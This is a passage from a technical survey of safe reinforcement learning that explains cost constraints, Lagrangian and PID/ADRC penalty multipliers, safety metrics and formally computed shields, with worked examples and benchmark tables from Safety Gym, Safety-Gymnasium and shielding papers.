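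Ray and colleagues recommend three measures. The first two are the final policy's average reward per episode and its average total cost per episode. The third, the *cost rate*, is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps, so it includes accidents that happen while the robot is still learning. Their cost limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a training run that averages exactly 25 has a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

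### A penalty that adjusts itself

The simpler method is the primal-dual optimisation that CPO had beaten in 2017, also known as the *Lagrangian method*. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $J_r$ is the policy's expected reward, $J_c$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the training program compares the measured cost with the limit and updates the multiplier,

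$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+K_I\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

and then improves the policy using the new penalty. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The constant $K_I$ sets how fast. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation, and notes that adding one to an existing training algorithm takes relatively little new code.

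Ray and colleagues added multipliers to PPO and to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), and compared the modified versions with CPO and with the originals, which ignore cost. They trained each method three times per environment, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO. Excess cost is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

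| Method | Final reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more than twice the reward of either Lagrangian method by breaking the limit. The benchmark ranks any policy that breaks the limit below any policy that keeps it. However, the Lagrangian methods sometimes kept the limit but earned little reward. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned none of PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5 per cent of it, while CPO earned 55 per cent with more excess cost than PPO.

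Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors, and infer that these environments are harder than the ones in its original tests. Multipliers probably cope better because they accumulate the measured cost above the limit. If a penalty is too weak, it keeps growing until the cost comes down, whatever the source of the error. CPO keeps no running total, so an error in the estimated gradients can recur at every update. The comparison also left out CPO's danger predictor, though CPO had come close to the limit without it in 2017.

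Later comparisons are mixed. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, also found that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, and that CPO-type methods kept their reward on complex robots but became less safe. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), which concerns hard constraints, CPO had a higher probability of a safe episode than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks, such as 0.86 against 0.47 on PointGoal, but CPO's reward score was negative on five of them. Both methods remain standard baselines. *CSPO*, for example, includes them in its tests on nine tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym.

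### Delay, overshoot and oscillation

The weakness of a learned multiplier is that it responds late. Suppose the cost limit is 25, the first policy has a cost of 45, the multiplier starts at 0, and $K_I$ is 0.05. Suppose also that a multiplier of 1 exactly balances the reward for taking risks, and that each policy update lowers the cost by 20 for every unit the multiplier is above 1 and raises it by 20 for every unit below 1.

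| Update | Measured cost | New multiplier | Cost of the next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 5 |

The first update only brings the penalty up to the balance point, so the cost stays at 45. At the third update, the cost is at the limit, but the multiplier is still 2 and pushes the cost down to 5, far lower than necessary. The multiplier then falls too far. Two more updates bring it back to 0 and the cost back to 45, and the cycle starts again.

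In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this pattern from control engineering. The multiplier is the running sum of past excesses, which makes it an *integral controller*. In training runs it trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as badly tuned integral controllers do. A larger integral gain $K_I$ shrinks the swings but can reduce reward. On one Doggo task with $K_I = 0.1$, the multiplier jumped between extremes and the policy earned less reward.

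Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard industrial design that adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\max(0,\,J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_{k-1}))\big).$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the current excess over the limit and $I_k$ is the accumulated excess, which cannot fall below zero. The proportional term acts immediately and disappears once the cost returns to the limit. In the example, with $K_P = 0.05$ and no derivative term, the first multiplier is 1 + 1 = 2 and the cost drops to 25. The proportional term is then zero, the multiplier returns to 1, and the cost stays at 25. With half that gain, the cost still oscillates, but with shrinking swings, taking the values 45, 35, 20, 17.5, 23.8, 28.1 and 27.2. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

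Real cost measurements are noisy, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed them before applying the new terms. They tested a wide range of gains on four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs per setting. Adding the proportional term reduced total excess cost during training on all four tasks when $K_I$ was below 0.1. In the thesis version of this work, Achiam reports that on the harder Doggo version of Goal, the proportional term also gave combinations of high reward and low excess cost that the plain multiplier did not reach at any setting. The advantage may depend on the task and the tuning, because *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers even after considerable tuning.

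### Estimating the disturbance

PID gains that suit one task may fail on another, and the relation between penalty and cost keeps changing as the policy learns. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats everything unknown about this relation as a single disturbance. Its method, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), estimates the disturbance from recent costs and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. PID control is a special case of ADRC.

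The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and tightens gradually. If the cost starts at $J_0$ and is not yet changing, the target after time $t$ is

$$r(t)=d+(J_0-d)(1+c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}.$$

With a starting cost of 45, a limit of 25 and $c_r = 0.1$ per update, the target is 39.7 after 10 updates and 25.8 after 50. Lowering the target gradually avoids the abrupt early corrections that cause overshoot, but by design it allows violations at the start of training.

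Zhang and colleagues tested the three kinds of multiplier with four training algorithms. The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost exceeded the limit for the plain, PID and ADRC multipliers, in that order. The algorithms DDPG and TD3 reuse stored experience.

| Algorithm | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 / 62 / 42 | 81 / 72 / 47 |
| TRPO | 55 / 45 / 29 | 64 / 49 / 34 |
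| DDPG | 66 / 52 / 47 | 71 / 72 / 68 |
| TD3 | 81 / 70 / 41 | 75 / 73 / 71 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, though the improvement was small for DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal. In a separate test with PPO on RacecarGoal, removing the gradual target raised the rate from 33 to 65 per cent. Even in the best result in the table, the policy was over its limit for 29 per cent of training. A proof shows that, with a high enough gain, ADRC estimates disturbances more accurately than integral control does. The proof uses a simplified model of how cost responds to the multiplier, with bounds on the disturbance that the program can only estimate from observed costs. All the experiments were in simulation.

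### A separate penalty for each state

A single multiplier penalizes cost at the same rate in every state, which can make a robot too cautious on open floor and not cautious enough beside an obstacle. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a second neural network that takes the state and outputs a multiplier for it. They also require the expected future cost to stay low from each starting state, not just on average over all of them.

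Earlier multiplier networks oscillated even more than single multipliers. Raising the penalty at one state also raises it at similar states, including safe ones, and later training can erase a penalty that the robot still needs. The new method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a quadratic penalty that responds immediately to a violation, before the multiplier has caught up. It also computes a target for each multiplier and trains the network to match it:

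$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\big(0,\;\lambda(x)+\rho\,F(x)\big),$$

where $F(x)$ is the predicted violation from state $x$ and $\rho$ the strength of the quadratic penalty. For example, if the multiplier at a state is 0.5, $\rho$ is 2, and the predicted future cost is 0.4 against a tolerance of 0.1, the target is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. At a state with the same multiplier and no predicted cost, it is 0.3.

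On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost among eight methods, including plain, PID and earlier state-wise multipliers. Maps of its learned penalties showed that the penalties around obstacles grew with the robot's speed, reflecting its longer braking distance. The earlier state-wise multiplier network marked almost the whole area as dangerous at high speed.

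### What convergence proofs promise

Jiaming Zhang and colleagues prove that ALaM's multipliers converge and that any policy that training converges to is optimal and meets every constraint. The proof assumes that the expected reward is concave in the policy and the cost is convex, that the networks represent their targets exactly, and that each policy update finds the true optimum. Deep networks do not generally satisfy these conditions. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues also relaxed the limit on future cost from zero to 0.1.

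Even where such assumptions hold, convergence proofs cover only the end of training. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs for ordinary multipliers have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

Other results bound the total violation over a training run, but this total can be misleading. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that all earlier bounds for primal-dual algorithms let a cautious policy in one round offset a violation in another. In the worked example, the six policies in a cycle have costs of 45, 45, 25, 5, 5 and 25. Their average equals the limit of 25, so the net violation is zero, although two of the six exceed the limit by 20.

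Müller and colleagues proved the first bound without such cancellation, for an algorithm that learns an explicit model of the decision problem. In their bound, the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode tends to zero, but the total may still grow without limit. If it grew with the square root of the number of episodes, a total excess of 100 after 1,000 episodes would become 1,000 after 100,000. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) also gives guarantees without cancellation, for a policy optimisation method.

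Ray and colleagues also observe that agents trained with standard methods that use neither a model nor a memory of past experience must keep having unsafe events to learn about them, which is a more basic obstacle to safe training.

### Long violations and short ones

Cost rate counts every unsafe step equally. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that average cost therefore treats rare, severe events like frequent, mild ones. They compare two robots that move past a forbidden zone and incur similar total costs. One spends 8 consecutive steps inside the zone, while the other crosses the edge several times but never stays inside for more than 3 steps. The second robot does less harm and learns more about where the boundary lies.

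Eckel and colleagues' measure, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), scores each episode by dividing its longest run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. In a 50-step episode, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06. EMCC averages the highest score from each batch of episodes over a third of training. In their experiments, Eckel and colleagues average only the worst tenth of batches.

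On one test task, CPO and WCSAC, a method that limits the average cost of the worst episodes, had the same cost rate of 0.11, but their EMCC scores in the last third of training were 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. A low score does not prove that a policy is safe, since on other tasks a Lagrangian method scored well by taking the shortest route through the forbidden zone. EMCC also treats longer violations as more severe, so a single high-speed collision counts for less than a slow drift across a line.

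A method can lower the average cost while making the worst episodes more costly. During training on a car task in *Saute RL*, PID multipliers had a lower average cost per episode than plain multipliers (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64).

### Does a constraint only move the problem?

All these methods and measures take the cost function as given, so they do not protect against a hazard its designer left out. Critics of constrained training conclude that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function.

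Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn people's intentions from data, since a program that can learn a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function the same way. They also conjecture that separating what a robot should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both jobs. This argument is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it, because every cost function in Safety Gym is hand-written and they leave the transfer of safety requirements between tasks to future work.

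Achiam later argued in his thesis that established engineering methods for writing safety requirements remain useful even though behaviour is hard to specify. He also noted that Safety Gym can help researchers judge a learning procedure, but its hazards are too crude for judging whether a real system is safe to deploy. He called for standard hazard analyses and tests for each field of use, because even the best constrained training cannot make a system give reliable medical advice unless someone has first assembled correct medical data and a way to evaluate the answers.

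## Shields computed from a model: the water tank and the problem of chance

In constrained training, a controller learns about danger from unsafe events, so some must occur. A shield instead relies on a rule the system must obey and a rough model of how the system can behave, both written by engineers beforehand. A program uses them to work out, before training, which actions are safe in each situation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this technique from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, to reinforcement learning. The paper's running example is a hot-water tank.

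### A rule for the valve

The tank holds up to 100 litres, and its users draw between 0 and 1 litre per second. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the inlet valve is open, and none when it is closed. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way not known in advance. The learning program has to learn when to open and close the valve to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

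Alshiekh and colleagues write these requirements in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

$$\begin{aligned} & G(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\;G(\text{level}<100)\\ & \wedge\;G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\ & \wedge\;G\big((\text{close}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big) \end{aligned}$$

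$G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step", so $XX$ means "two steps ahead". The second line means that whenever the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds later. The method handles only *safety specifications*, which are rules that, if broken, are broken by some definite moment, such as a rule that the tank must never overflow. It cannot enforce a rule that the tank must eventually fill up, because however long the tank has gone without filling, it might still fill later.

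A standard algorithm turns the formula into an *automaton*, a finite list of conditions with rules for moving between them. For the tank, the automaton has to track whether the valve is open or closed and how many more seconds it must stay that way. The rule can therefore depend on the past, whereas the costs in Safety Gym depend only on what the robot is touching at the moment.

### The tank as a game

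The shield also needs an *abstraction*, a simplified finite model of the tank. It must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real tank can do and possibly more. It has no probabilities, and it leaves out the heater because energy use is irrelevant to the rule. Each second, the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open or fall by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed.

The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a *safety game* for two players. Each second, the environment chooses the next water level within these ranges, and the controller responds with a valve command. The controller wins if play continues forever without violating the rule. A controller that can beat an opponent trying to make the tank overflow will also cope with the tank's real users, who have no such aim.

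The *winning region* is the set of game states from which the controller can always avoid losing. To find it, the program starts with every state that does not violate the rule. It then removes the states from which the environment can force play out of the remaining set, whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove.

Suppose the level is a whole number of litres and the safe range is 1 to 99. If the valve has to stay open for one more second at 98 litres, the level may reach 100, so the first pass removes this state. If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds at 96 litres, the level may be 98 with one second to go. The first pass removed that state, so the second pass removes the 96-litre state. In this version of the game, the first pass removes six states, the second three, and the third none. The game that Alshiekh and colleagues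 built has 602 states, most of them winning.

The winning region is a control invariant set, like the set of states from which the car could still brake in time. The shield permits a command only if every water level that could result keeps the tank in this region.

| Valve at present | Open command | Close command |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | up to 93 litres | from 2 litres |
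| Open for at least 3 seconds | up to 97 litres | from 4 litres |
| Opened less than 3 seconds ago | required | blocked |
| Closed less than 3 seconds ago | blocked | required |

Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits of 93 and 4 litres, and the same arithmetic gives the other two. Opening the valve at 93 litres commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can raise the level to 99. Closing it at 4 litres stops the inflow for three seconds, which can lower the level to 1. At 3 litres the shield therefore keeps the valve open, even though closing it would be safe if nobody drew water.

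### Before or after the policy chooses

A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the policy propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The post-posed design also works with a policy that was trained without a shield. To interfere less, the shield can let the policy rank several actions by preference, and the shield then selects the first safe one.

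When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the training program can either penalize the rejected action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to stay on after training.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shields improved performance during learning in every case. In most experiments, however, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one. This happened even when every blocked action earned a negative reward during training.

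### Why the guarantee holds for any learner

If the tank starts in the winning region, the shield provably keeps it safe. Every state in the region has at least one permitted command, and every permitted command keeps the tank in the region, so by induction the tank never leaves. As with other safety filters, the proof does not depend on the policy, which could pick commands at random. It does assume that the abstraction covers the real tank's behaviour and that the shield receives the correct water level.

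Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes no more than safety requires. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the policy did afterwards.

Learning algorithms also keep their convergence guarantees, because the environment and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process. This generally requires the policy to observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open. If the shield has to choose a replacement action itself, it must also use a rule that doesn't change over time.

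### Safety and learning speed in the first experiments

The experiments used the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or another moving agent, and in one of them it was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps. The car had to drive around a block without touching the walls. Computing the shields for these tasks and the tank took two seconds or less.

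Shielded agents never crashed in the grid worlds or the car simulation, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out, but not while it has plenty of oxygen left and no rescued divers on board. The shielded agent never broke these rules and scored about as well as the unshielded one.

The shield's effect on learning speed varied. On the tank, two standard algorithms reached an optimal policy with or without a shield, but did so much sooner with one. Shielded agents also tended to learn faster in the grid worlds, where each rejected proposal gave the program an extra update. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. The only evidence on learning speed is a set of curves for these small tasks, so the results do not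 show that shields speed up learning in general. The safety results have firmer support because they follow from the proof.

The shields also had unusually good information. Their models of the grid worlds were exact, and the Seaquest shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the emulator, while the agent received only the screen image. A shield on a real machine would have to get such information from sensors.

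### When every action carries some risk

The tank's flows vary within hard limits, which many systems lack. If every route a drone could take has a small chance of ending in a crash, the environment can win the safety game from every state, so the winning region is empty.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, extend the classical shield to such cases by permitting only the actions with the lowest attainable risk. Let $V_{\min}(x)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from state $x$ under any policy, and let $Q_{\min}(x,u)$ be the same probability if the first action is $u$. The extended shield permits $u$ only if $Q_{\min}(x,u) = V_{\min}(x)$. If some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, however small. In one test on a 15-cell grid with slippery floors and a pit, the shield left only 2 per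 cent of a reward-seeking agent's choices unchanged.

A *δ-shield* relaxes this condition. In the form that Heck and colleagues analyse, it permits an action if

$$\delta\,Q_{\min}(x,u)\le V_{\min}(x),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may at most double the lowest attainable risk. With $\delta = 1$, the shield is the classical one, and with $\delta = 0$ it permits everything. Because the test is relative, it always leaves at least one action available, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

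However, the condition applies to each step separately, and the risks add up. One of Heck and colleagues' examples has three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can take a risky action that fails 10 per cent of the time or a safe one that never fails. The third stage fails 10 per cent of the time whatever the agent does. Suppose the overall limit is 20 per cent. One risky action gives a failure probability of 19 per cent, which is acceptable, but two give 27.1 per cent. At both stages, the risky action raises the lowest attainable risk from 10 to 19 per cent, so a δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ permits it both times. To meet the limit, a shield would have to account for the agent's earlier actions.

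Limited lookahead is a second source of error in practice. To save computation, the δ-shields that Könighofer and colleagues describe count only violations within the next $k$ steps, so the agent can reach a state in which every available action is likely to cause a violation soon.

### Why no shield can guarantee both safety and freedom

For rules that allow no failures at all, the classical shield is both safe and minimally restrictive. Heck and colleagues prove that this combination is impossible for any failure limit strictly between 0 and 1. They ask for two properties:

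- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the shield receives, the shielded policy fails with a probability no higher than the limit.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield never alters a policy that already meets the limit.

When the limit is 0.5, a small example is enough for the proof. After an opening move, the agent goes to a left or a right branch, each with probability 0.5. In either branch it can take a safe action or a fatal one that always leads to the bad state. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one branch meets the limit because it fails with probability 0.5, but a policy that takes it in both branches always fails.

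Suppose the agent follows the policy that always takes the fatal action, and it lands in the left branch. If the shield replaces the action, it must do the same for a policy that is fatal on the left but safe on the right, because the two policies have behaved identically so far. The second policy meets the limit, so the shield is not strongly permissive. If the shield allows the action, it must replace the fatal action on the right, since otherwise the agent is certain to fail. But then it also alters a policy that is safe on the left and fatal on the right, which meets the limit too. Either way, the shield lacks one of the two properties.

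A failure probability depends on what the policy would do in every branch, but the shield observes only the branch that occurs. Adding randomness to the shield does not help, because the theorem already covers shields that replace one probability distribution over actions with another. The theorem would not apply to a program that could inspect the policy's behaviour in all branches beforehand. But such a program would not be a shield in this sense, and it would have to analyse the neural network, a task that shields are meant to make unnecessary.

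### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues design shields that keep one and weaken the other. The *optimistic shield* keeps strong permissiveness. It supposes that the policy would take the safest actions in all the branches it did not visit, and adds up the extra risk along the actual path. For a policy that picks one definite action $u_k$ in each state $x_k$, this is

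$$\text{incurred risk}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big[Q_{\min}(x_k,u_k)-V_{\min}(x_k)\big],$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of following the observed path up to step $k$. The shield permits an action as long as the total stays within the limit minus $V_{\min}(x_0)$, the risk that nobody can avoid.

In the three-stage example, the shield has a budget of 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. The first risky action uses 9. The second would add 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the shield blocks it, and the overall failure probability is 19 per cent. In the two-branch example, though, a fatal action in either branch uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the budget, so the shield permits both and the agent always fails.

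The *pessimistic shield* keeps strong safety instead. It assumes the policy would take the most dangerous actions in every other branch, and permits a risky action only after the policy has been cautious enough to offset that danger. In the three-stage example, it blocks the first risky action but permits the second. In the two-branch example, it blocks both fatal actions, although permitting one of them would be acceptable.

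A *saturated shield* is strongly safe and cannot permit any more policies without losing that property. For the two branches, one such shield permits the fatal action only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. A third permits it with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, so the overall probability of failure is at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. None is better in general, since each permits policies that the others block.

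| Shield | Keeps failures within the limit | Leaves safe policies unaltered | In the two-branch example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | yes, if any policy can | only when the limit is zero | blocks both fatal actions |
| Optimistic | no | yes | permits both |
| Pessimistic | yes | no, very cautious | blocks both |
| Saturated | yes | as many as a safe shield can | permits one, or shares the risk |

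Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but give no general algorithm for finding one directly. Instead, their program works towards one step by step, starting with the classical shield and going through a log of the policy's choices. It adds each choice to the permitted ones if the worst policy the enlarged shield allows still meets the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice early in the log can use up allowed risk and leave too little for a more valuable one later.

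An online version builds the log while the agent runs. It blocks an unfamiliar risky choice the first time, then checks it and may permit it from the next episode on. Checking and permitting choices within the same episode would be unsafe. In the two-branch example, the agent would be permitted to take the fatal action on whichever branch it was sent to, because the check on each branch would not account for the other.

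### Measured failure rates and permissiveness

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks: the slippery corridor, a battery-powered device that handles incoming requests, and a smaller and a larger drone delivery task. The table shows results for agents trained for reward alone. Each cell gives the failure probability and the share of choices the shield left unchanged, both in per cent. The table uses an additive δ-shield, which limits how much an action may raise the risk, because the multiplicative version behaved exactly like the classical shield on these tasks.

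| Task and limit | No shield | Classical | δ-shield | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10 | 12.5 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 10.1 / 21 | 0 / 2 | 10.0 / 20 | 10.0 / 20 |
| Battery, 5 | 47.9 | 0 / 77 | 47.9 / 100 | 16.1 / 100 | 0 / 77 | 4.7 / 84 | 5.0 / 85 |
| Small drone task, 20 | 24.0 | 0 / 21 | 24.0 / 100 | 24.2 / 100 | 0 / 21 | 16.0 / 54 | 20.0 / 66 |
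| Large drone task, 20 | 91.2 | 0 / 16 | 13.9 / 92 | 58.6 / 97 | 0 / 16 | 19.7 / 73 | 20.0 / 74 |

The online and offline shields stayed within every limit and permitted more than the classical shield. The pessimistic shield was at least as cautious as the classical one. The δ-shield was unpredictable. On the battery task and the small drone task, it permitted everything and exceeded the limit, while in the corridor it permitted almost nothing. On the large drone task, it had fewer failures and fewer interventions than any of the guaranteed shields, but the designer could not have known this without a separate check.

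The offline shield, which is built from logs, allowed a randomly moving agent in the small drone task no more than the classical shield did, even after a million steps of experience. Such an agent seldom repeats a path exactly, so permission for one path rarely applies again. Heck and colleagues also tried shields that consider only the current state rather than the path taken to it. These allowed random agents more than the offline shield did in the battery task and the small drone task, but allowed reward-seeking agents much less in both drone tasks.

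The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 choices per second, including simulation time, against 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield, so speed was not a serious obstacle. A more serious limitation is that all these guarantees assume that the engineers know every transition probability in the model.

### ProSh: a learned estimate in place of the model

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a model and limit the expected cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Their method, ProSh, gives the agent a *risk budget*, the expected cost it may still incur, and adds it to the state. A neural network, the *backup critic*, estimates the lowest future cost attainable after each action. A separate backup policy learns to take the actions with the lowest estimated cost.

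The agent proposes a probability distribution over actions and assigns part of the budget to each. If the total exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the backup action with just enough probability to bring the average down to the budget. Suppose the proposal has an expected cost of 8, the backup action has an expected cost of 2, and the budget is 5. Ignoring discounting, the shield takes the backup action with probability (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5, which makes the average cost 5. A classical shield could not do this, because it evaluates each action separately.

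The accuracy of the critic replaces knowledge of the model. If the critic's largest error over all states and actions is $\Delta$, and the budget at the start is large enough to cover the estimated backup cost, then

$$\text{expected discounted cost}\;\le\;\text{starting budget}+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the last term is $200\,\Delta$. An error of 0.05 would therefore add 10 to the permitted cost, and the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.005 everywhere to keep the excess below 1. Accuracy of this kind is hard to establish for a neural network, and the bound is loosest early in training, when the critic has seen little data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy as future work. They prove that shielding preserves optimal performance only for deterministic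 environments.

The experiments compared ProSh with methods including CPO and two that use Lagrange multipliers, on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three runs each. On two tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stayed under the cost limit throughout training. On two tasks in which a robot circles inside a boundary, it stayed under the limit after a short initial period. On the two Goal tasks, its average cost was below the limit, but the spread across runs extended above it. PPO-Saute, which also tracks a remaining safety budget, was safer on the Goal tasks but earned very little reward.

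### RECREG: a risk allowance for each step

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the probability of violating a rule, which can depend on the past, as the valve rule does. It trains a *task policy* for reward and a *backup policy* for safety. At step $t$, the shield allows the task policy's action only if the probability of ever violating the rule is below $\varepsilon_t$ when the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The allowances $\varepsilon_t$ for all steps add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the overall limit.

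Unlike a δ-shield, this scheme accounts for how risk accumulates. If the backup policy took over for good, the system would fail with some probability. That probability stays the same on average while the backup policy acts, and each action by the task policy can raise it by at most $\varepsilon_t$. The overall failure probability is therefore at most the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the allowances $\varepsilon_t$, whatever the task policy does.

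Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem gives a limit of $\varepsilon$, but it requires only that the starting risk and the sum of the allowances each stay within $\varepsilon$, which is not quite enough to guarantee that limit. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent. If an unavoidable first step fails 0.9 per cent of the time and the task policy then takes a permitted action with a risk just under 0.5 per cent, the total risk is about 1.4 per cent. The limit holds if the starting risk and the allowances add up to no more than $\varepsilon$.

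The shield is less permissive as a result, as the theorem by Heck and colleagues requires. Dividing a risk limit of 1 per cent equally over 100 steps allows each action a risk of only 0.01 per cent. In the two-branch example, RECREG would block both fatal actions, because each is certain to fail once the agent has reached its branch.

RECREG has three modes. In the exact mode, engineers supply the transition probabilities, and the guarantee applies from the first episode. In the model-based mode, the program estimates the probabilities by counting how often each action led to each state. In the model-free mode, it learns the risk of each action without a model of the transitions. Both learning modes assume that danger becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps $H$. For example, a car that is too close to a wall to brake in time will soon hit it.

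The model-based guarantee also requires enough data. The necessary number of visits to each combination of state and action grows in proportion to

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\Big)^2 |S|,$$

multiplied by a logarithm, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon'$ is an error tolerance smaller than $\varepsilon_t$. With $H = 10$, $\varepsilon' = 0.001$ and 100 states, the expression comes to 10 billion visits, before the logarithm and constant factors. These visits include dangerous actions in dangerous states, so an agent that starts without a model cannot collect all the data safely. The guarantee for the model-free mode holds only once the estimates have converged.

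The results in small environments were much better than one would expect from these numbers. Both learning modes reached the required safety in nearly all tests, and most of the exceptions were in larger environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier method that also needs the full model but divides the risk among possible next states.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: reward / safety | ProbShield: reward / safety |
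|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
| BridgeCrossing | 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.000 | 0.93 / 0.978 |
| ColourBombV2 | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
| MiniPacman | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.966 / 0.993 |

RECREG earned more reward on every task. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once, by no more than the reported variation in the measurements.

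For tasks with images, Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the tables with DreamerV3, a system that learns a neural model of its environment and uses it to simulate futures. On Seaquest, this version earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and had a low rate of violations, including of the rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its safety guarantee depends on the learned model being accurate, which nobody has proved.

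### Large models and wrong models

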